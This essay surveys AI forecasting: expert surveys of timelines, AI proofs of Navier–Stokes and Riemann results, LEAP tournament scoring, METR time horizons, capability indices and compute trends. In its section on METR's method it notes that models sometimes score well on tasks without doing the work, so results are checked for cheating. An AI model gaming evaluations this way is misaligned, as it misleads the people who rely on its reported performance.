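Grace's team invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts reports that the survey grew from about 700 participants and two venues in 2022 to 2,778 participants and six venues in 2023. For the latest round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing answers from people it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered.

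The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence", which is close to general AI, will arrive. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and should consider feasibility, not adoption. Some give the year by which they think the chance reaches a given level, and others give the chance by a given year. The team combines the answers and reports the year in which the combined chance reaches 50%.

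Other participants estimate when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the 50% dates for both questions. The dates for occupations in 2022 and 2023 come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | – |
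| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022 (AI Impacts first gave the 2022 figure as 2059). It then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. This abrupt change of opinion probably reflects researchers noticing what language models could do as much as any jump in the models.

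The gap between the two forecasts is hard to justify. An occupation is a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves. Grace's team does not know why the gap is so large, though the wording may explain part of it.

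Two ministers could therefore cite the same survey for dates more than a working lifetime apart. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the answers to the two questions and quoting a range instead of a single year. Its combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Such a wide range doesn't help much in setting a date for policy, but it reflects what the researchers know more fairly than a single year does.

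The sample may also be skewed, possibly in both directions. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can do. Grace's team thinks the survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, because those companies now publish less in the venues where the survey finds people to invite.

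The respondents disagreed on what governments should do with their forecasts. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. The respondents agreed more on research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

### Mathematics as a test

None of the dates predicted for general AI has arrived yet, but the surveys also ask about narrower achievements, and one of the hardest has already happened. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them.

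In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank and 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median date for solving a Millennium Prize-level problem was about 2054. That date had moved about four years later since 2023, while the median date for AI to beat humans at every task had moved five years earlier, to 2042.

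In the 2024 medians, machines outperform people at every task twelve years before they solve a great open problem. It seems likely that respondents considered each question on its own and that nobody compared the answers, though someone could defend the order by pointing out that almost no human worker can solve such problems either.

AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem 21 months after the survey. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that one of the company's internal systems found. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The system proved that it can, with a vortex that tightens as its speed grows without limit, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

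The work took less than a week. OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two mathematicians had solved a related problem, and had a checked proof by 6 September. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, first spent about 50 hours on a similar problem. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

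On 6 October OpenAI released findings on 377 more mathematical problems, in fields from number theory to topology, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. That breadth suggests the September result was not just luck. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. Roman Sauer found a geometric trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Tim Santens was most surprised by a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had considered "complete science fiction".

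Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read.

Other people still checked the proof within a day, as Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

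The Navier–Stokes proof is a clearer test of the survey forecasts because the AI agents found it themselves. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge directed Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award him the prize, whose rules predate such systems, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying", and noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. These are good reasons to keep studying the proof, but the survey forecasts were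 only about when AI would solve such a problem.

The median date of 2054 means that the typical respondent saw an even chance of a solution within about thirty years. If that chance were spread evenly over time, the chance of a solution by September 2026 would be about 4%. So the researchers, taken together, thought the outcome very unlikely, and a research council that planned by their median would have expected to have a generation to prepare. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that OpenAI's October release had "wiped out" whole research programmes in a day.

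Researchers have underestimated the pace of some AI progress, but not all of it. In the first survey, they expected self-driving trucks within about twelve years. VentureBeat (2017) called this ridiculous because carmakers were talking about highly automated cars by 2020 or sooner. Almost a decade later, the researchers' estimate looks better than the carmakers'. The 2016 Stanford panel's record shows a similar contrast between software and road vehicles.

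### Tournaments and the LEAP panel

The surveys record opinions without scoring the people who give them, which tournaments are meant to fix. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities, then argued in teams and tried to persuade one another. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025, earlier than both groups expected, and the superforecasters' date was further off than the experts'. The superforecasters' good record in geopolitics was evidently not enough for them to foresee progress in AI, and arguing with experts had not closed the gap between the two groups.

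The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of its forecasts.

A panel usually combines its members' answers by taking the median, because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. If five people give an event chances of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10%, whereas the average is about 19%. But the median doesn't show how much people disagree. In 2025 LEAP asked its experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter gave it a chance of about 81%, and another quarter only about 30%. An official who saw only the middle of that range would not have known that many experts thought a solution likely.

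Once the outcome is known, the organisers can score each forecast. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Millennium question, a forecast of 81% now scores 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49. Forecasters who exaggerate can expect worse scores on average. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by saying it is zero.

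The Millennium question also shows why early scores can mislead. Its deadline was 2040, but a proof settled it fourteen years early. If AI had failed, the sceptics could not have been scored as correct until 2040. Questions settled before their deadlines therefore tend to favour people who expect fast progress. This bias cannot account for all the errors described below, because some of the questions had 2025 deadlines that have now passed.

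Some questions, such as whether AI progress has been "slow" or "rapid", have no clear outcome. For these, LEAP asks its members to predict how the panel itself will vote later. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that the world most resembles the rapid scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still predict that 23% of the panel would vote for "rapid". The institute at first presented one of these results as a plain probability, but corrected the wording after a critic known as titotal objected.

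In the panel's eighth round, in spring 2026, the superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group saw an even chance that AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, a model had already reached three hours in April, during the survey or just before it.

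### Todd's scoring of October 2026

Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panellist, compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. In March 2025 he had argued there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. The table shows the main results from his article.

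| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
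| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Output and employment across the economy | Most forecasters | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The revenue figure is annualized from the pace at the time, and the outcome comes from Epoch AI's data on AI companies. Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath. Todd made the first two forecasts for LEAP in August 2025. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on both, so most of the others missed by more. He had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030.

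Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though Todd thinks only by a little. He suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to eighteen months. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, was also among the more accurate forecasts. According to a July update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the scenario's measurable predictions came true at about 75% of the pace it set.

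Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and a different selection can give a very different result. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, scores the most widely publicised predictions. By September it had settled five and judged only one correct, the olympiad gold. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

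The two records conflict less than they seem to. Bold public claims attract attention partly because they are extreme, so a list of them will include many that were too early. The ledger also counts a prediction as a failure whether it was six months or twenty years early, so it is a poor measure of pace. But Todd's article relies heavily on mathematics, programming and company revenue, areas where growth has been unusually fast. The yearly AI Digest survey has a similar bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that this helps to track a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, which would show up first in tests of coding and reasoning.

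The last two rows of the table may matter more for policy than the first three. The forecasters who were off by years on mathematics were nearly right about the workplace. Portfolio reports that LEAP's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. To reach 18% from 5.7% at the end of 2025, use would have to grow by about 26% a year, which is fast for a workplace habit but slow compared with the rise in test scores. Over the past two years, a labour ministry could reasonably have relied on the workplace forecasts, but the capability forecasts were too inaccurate for a security agency to rely on.

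### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. When he made his early forecasts, AI had recently begun to improve faster, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often settled on a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Expecting a pace midway between the old and new trends was sensible in early 2025, since a burst of progress can fade, as the pandemic's boost to internet use did. Forecasters had only a few months of data on reasoning models, and Epoch AI would not test for the acceleration for another year. But the faster trend continued. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the old pace would have added 9 points in eighteen months and the new one 21. A forecaster who chose the midpoint would have expected 15 and been about five months behind by the end.

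An error of five months is too small to explain forecasts that were wrong by years. Much of the remaining error comes from how people read percentages. On a test that AI has barely begun to solve, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks tiny, and many people would expect the next rise to be about as small.

The reason is easier to see in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model gets one answer right for every 49 wrong at 2%, and one for every 24 wrong at 4%, so this rise multiplies its odds by 2.04. A rise from 10% to 20% takes the odds from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4, which multiplies them by 2.25, while a rise from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23. Taking natural logarithms of these factors gives step sizes that can be added together, in this case 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20. The step from 2% to 4% is therefore 88% as large as the step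 from 10% to 20%, and about three and a half times as large as the step from 10% to 12%.

If the odds grow by the same factor in each period, the score follows the same S-curve as the spread of the internet. The next table shows this pattern for an invented test on which a model starts at 2% and its odds double every six months. The last column shows the prediction from a straight line through the first two scores.

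| Time | Right answers per wrong answer | Actual score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 0.04 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 year | 0.08 | 8% | 6% |
| 2 years | 0.33 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 1.31 | 57% | 14% |
| 4 years | 5.22 | 84% | 17% |

After a year the two columns still differ by only two points, so the straight-line forecast seems to work. Three years later the forecast is 67 points too low, although the pace of improvement has not changed. The forecaster would probably report a sudden leap sometime in the third year.

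Progress in odds is steady only if the difficulty of the questions is spread in a suitable way, and a test with some faulty questions may have a ceiling below 100%. Using odds also would not have made every forecast accurate. Todd's figures for FrontierMath, 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, imply that the odds would multiply by about 2.9 a year, if the second figure is for the end of 2030. The actual score at the end of 2025 was 40%. At the pace Todd's figures imply, it would have reached about 60% by September 2026. It reached 94%, which means that the odds multiplied by more than 23 in about nine months. Measuring progress in odds would have removed part of the error, but AI was also improving several times faster than Todd had assumed.

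Forecasting the Millennium problems involved another mistake, about what the tests measure. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, about what the researchers' median of 2054 implies if the chance is spread evenly over time. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Many sceptics shared that view, which was plausible because nobody can train a model by checking its answers against a solution that doesn't exist. When Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon produce new ideas of this kind in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

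Schmidt was right about mathematics, but his earlier forecast for internet access had been far too high. People who usually expect fast change will look prescient when change is fast, so one success is weak evidence of good judgement. Todd corrected both of his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts became more accurate afterwards. But his forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue will reach a yearly rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may now prove too high. That is more than twice the rate at which OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July.

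## Extending the measured trends to 2030

Most forecasters who relied on judgement underestimated AI progress. An alternative is to measure the pace and assume it continues. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

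### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to complete each task as fast as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR averages the times of those who succeed and treats the result as the task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

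METR then connects a model to the software it needs to act as an agent and runs it six times on each task. Staff check the results for cheating, since models sometimes score well without doing the work. They then fit a logistic curve like the one that describes the spread of the internet, but this one falls because models are less likely to succeed at longer tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it shows an 80% chance.

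*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at about 55 and 20 minutes, and those two points are enough to draw the whole curve.

| Time a skilled person needs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 91% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 26% |
| 4 hours | 12% |

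The curve therefore implies that the same model's horizon at 99% reliability is about two minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that the curve may have this shape because an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Halving the failure rate would then double the horizon. If an agent completes half of 55-minute tasks, this rule predicts that it completes 80% of 18-minute tasks, close to the 20 minutes that METR measured.

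The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR first tested it. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less.

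### How fast the horizon is growing

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They calculated that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend held and applied to real work.

The first five rows of the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information.

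| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling times. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 95% ranges for some of them.

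| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks alone made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, because older models' scores fell and newer models' scores rose. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

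The figures for the newest models are the least certain. METR cannot tell at what task length a model's success rate falls to 50% unless it includes tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so its horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those.

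The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time as well, and the check could not rule this out.

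Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily after that. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so the trend probably exaggerates their progress in those years. The doublings since then represent larger gains in ability.

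### Two gradual paths to 2030

In April 2026 a model reached an 80% horizon of three hours. December 2030 is 56 months later. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will double eight times by then and reach about 770 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will double fourteen times and reach about 49,000 hours, or about 25 working years of 2,000 hours each. The next table also shows METR's estimate of the pace since 2023, with the low and high ends of its range. METR calculated that range for the 50% horizon but found a very similar trend for the 80% horizon.

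| Doubling time | 80% horizon in December 2030 | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 770 hours | 4½ months |
| 161 days | 4,600 hours | 2 years |
| 131 days | 25,000 hours | 12 years |
| 4 months | 49,000 hours | 25 years |
| 107 days | 190,000 hours | 94 years |

Progress is gradual in every row, since each assumes a constant doubling time. But at 770 hours, a company could give an AI a project that would take an engineer four and a half months and expect a good result 80% of the time. People would still decide which projects to start and how they fit together. At 49,000 hours, the AI could complete work that would take one person most of a career. If that ability extended beyond software, most research and engineering jobs would change.

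The projected 2030 horizon is very sensitive to the doubling time. Rounding METR's 131 days down to four months, a difference of nine days, doubles the projection. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in April was less than half the estimated three hours, it would reach three hours about five months later at the four-month doubling time.

The two paths separate fairly soon. By April 2027, the slower one gives an 80% horizon of about 10 hours and the faster one 24. With error ranges like those on Claude Opus 4.6, one model's result would not be enough to show which path AI is on, but results from a year of new models probably would be. On the faster path, the measure will become unusable well before 2030, because METR cannot time people on tasks that take 25 years.

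The pace may slow. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it takes a sizeable share, that spending can grow only as fast as the budget, so the essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no slowdown so far. The horizon has grown faster than cautious forecasts predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes guessing 24 hours for the end of 2026, shortly before Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

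### Test tasks and real work

Even an accurate trend may describe only the kind of work that METR tests. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The tasks have clear goals, rarely penalize mistakes and never involve working with anyone else. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that half the attempts still fail at the 50% horizon, which is a poor result for anyone who needs dependable work.

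AI companies' internal data support part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed real research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough curve through these figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but remained far below the working week that METR found for GPT-6 Astra. If both horizons kept growing at those rates, the horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI would lag about a year and a half behind the one on METR's tests. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only four percentages, and OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

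The lag may be growing at higher levels of reliability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that projections from test results greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. Growth at the 80% level matters more than growth at the 50% level to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

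Performance also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. In METR's November tests, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can reward a correct program much more easily than a good choice of research question.

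The 2030 projections therefore apply best to software, especially to tasks whose results a computer can check. Other fields may follow the same trend from a lower starting point. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Telling a steeper trend from a jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests than METR's tasks. It uses more than three dozen tests and includes an AI model only if it has scores on at least four, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model together, so AI models that took only hard tests can be compared on one scale with those that took easy ones. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of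 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar but smaller change in METR's horizons, which began growing 40% faster in October 2024. These dates are approximate because the method assumes each trend changed at a single moment. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

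As in the parcel example, a gap above the old line that keeps growing indicates a steeper trend. The next table extends the old trend of 8 points a year forward from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compares it with later record scores.

| Date | Best new model | Score | Old trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 133.9 | 8.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 136.6 | 10.2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 139.0 | 11.0 |
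| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 141.3 | 12.7 |

The gap was already large in December 2024, which is consistent with the small jump that came with the first reasoning models. It then grew by more than four points in eleven months, which a single jump would not explain. But the scores have margins of error of two to four points, so a cautious observer could hardly have been sure of the steeper trend before the end of 2025. When Epoch AI later tested different curves, several that bend upwards fit nearly as well as two straight lines, so the data did not determine a precise growth rate.

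The same question has since arisen about Anthropic. After examining the company's internal data for eleven weeks, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities there had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, once unreleased models are included, the data cannot be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in the rate of improvement. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue for that explanation. Outsiders may therefore mistake a steeper trend for a jump because companies do not publish results for every model.

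Progress at OpenAI seems closer to the industry's trend. Its own version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will reach about 225 by the end of 2030. The gain since Gemini 3 Pro would then be about three and a half times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. At the old pace of 8 points a year, the gain would be about twice that distance. These figures don't measure which jobs the model could do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

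### Computing power, money, data and electricity

Extending a capability trend assumes that companies can keep paying for whatever drives it. Epoch AI examined that assumption in *AI in 2030* (2025). The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ operations, thousands of times as many as GPT-4 needed. Its computers would cost more than $100 billion and draw several gigawatts, each about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI thought this growth could probably continue until 2030.

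Money looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, which is what one of the computing clusters projected by Epoch AI would cost. However, this revenue is not profit, and the companies still depend on investors who expect much more revenue.

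Epoch AI expected there to be enough public human writing to train models until about 2027. Since that forecast, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which lets a model produce its own practice material in subjects where a computer can check the answers. This eases the shortage for mathematics and programming, but helps much less with work that needs human judgement.

Electricity supply may be harder to expand, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Epoch AI thought developers could get around delays by installing gas turbines, solar panels and batteries at their own sites, and by spreading one training run over several places. Some of the necessary sites were already under construction when it made the projection, including OpenAI's roughly one-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas.

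METR saw no major limit in algorithms, computing power or data at Anthropic that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study. Even if the conclusion is correct, it covers only one year, which leaves most of the period to 2030 uncertain.

AI improves with more computing power, and also because developers learn to get more from each operation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 6 million hours of chip time to train this year would take 1 million next year and about 170,000 the year after. A law that applies only above a fixed number of training operations would therefore miss increasingly capable models.

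The efficiency gains also reduce the effect of any limit on chips or power. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, together they are equivalent to a 27-fold increase in computing power each year. If training compute stopped growing, the sixfold gain would remain, which on a logarithmic scale is a little over half the previous pace. The slowdown would probably be greater than this, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

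AI capability can grow faster even when growth in computing power does not speed up. This happened recently at Anthropic, where METR was sure that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in compute. Marcus credits much of the recent progress in programming to tools that run and check a model's code, rather than to larger models. A projection of chips and electricity can show whether supply can sustain a trend, but it would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic.

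### Emergent abilities

Average scores can rise smoothly while a particular skill seems to appear suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in smaller models' results. On one test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right until they had about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and then their scores rose sharply.

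Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring made the skills look sudden. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly right answer. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the same family of models improved smoothly. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

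A task with 20 steps, all of which must go right, shows the effect.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Between the second row and the last, the model's success rate on each step rises by nine percentage points, and its success rate on the whole task rises by 70. Someone who sees only finished tasks would report a sudden new ability, although counting errors would show a fall from ten in every hundred steps to one.

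The table assumes that the steps are independent, which is only roughly true. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which early mistakes made later ones more likely, although a model that reasoned before answering stayed fairly steady over 100 turns. Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. So the chance of finishing could be lower or higher than the table shows, but it would still change faster than the chance of getting one step right.

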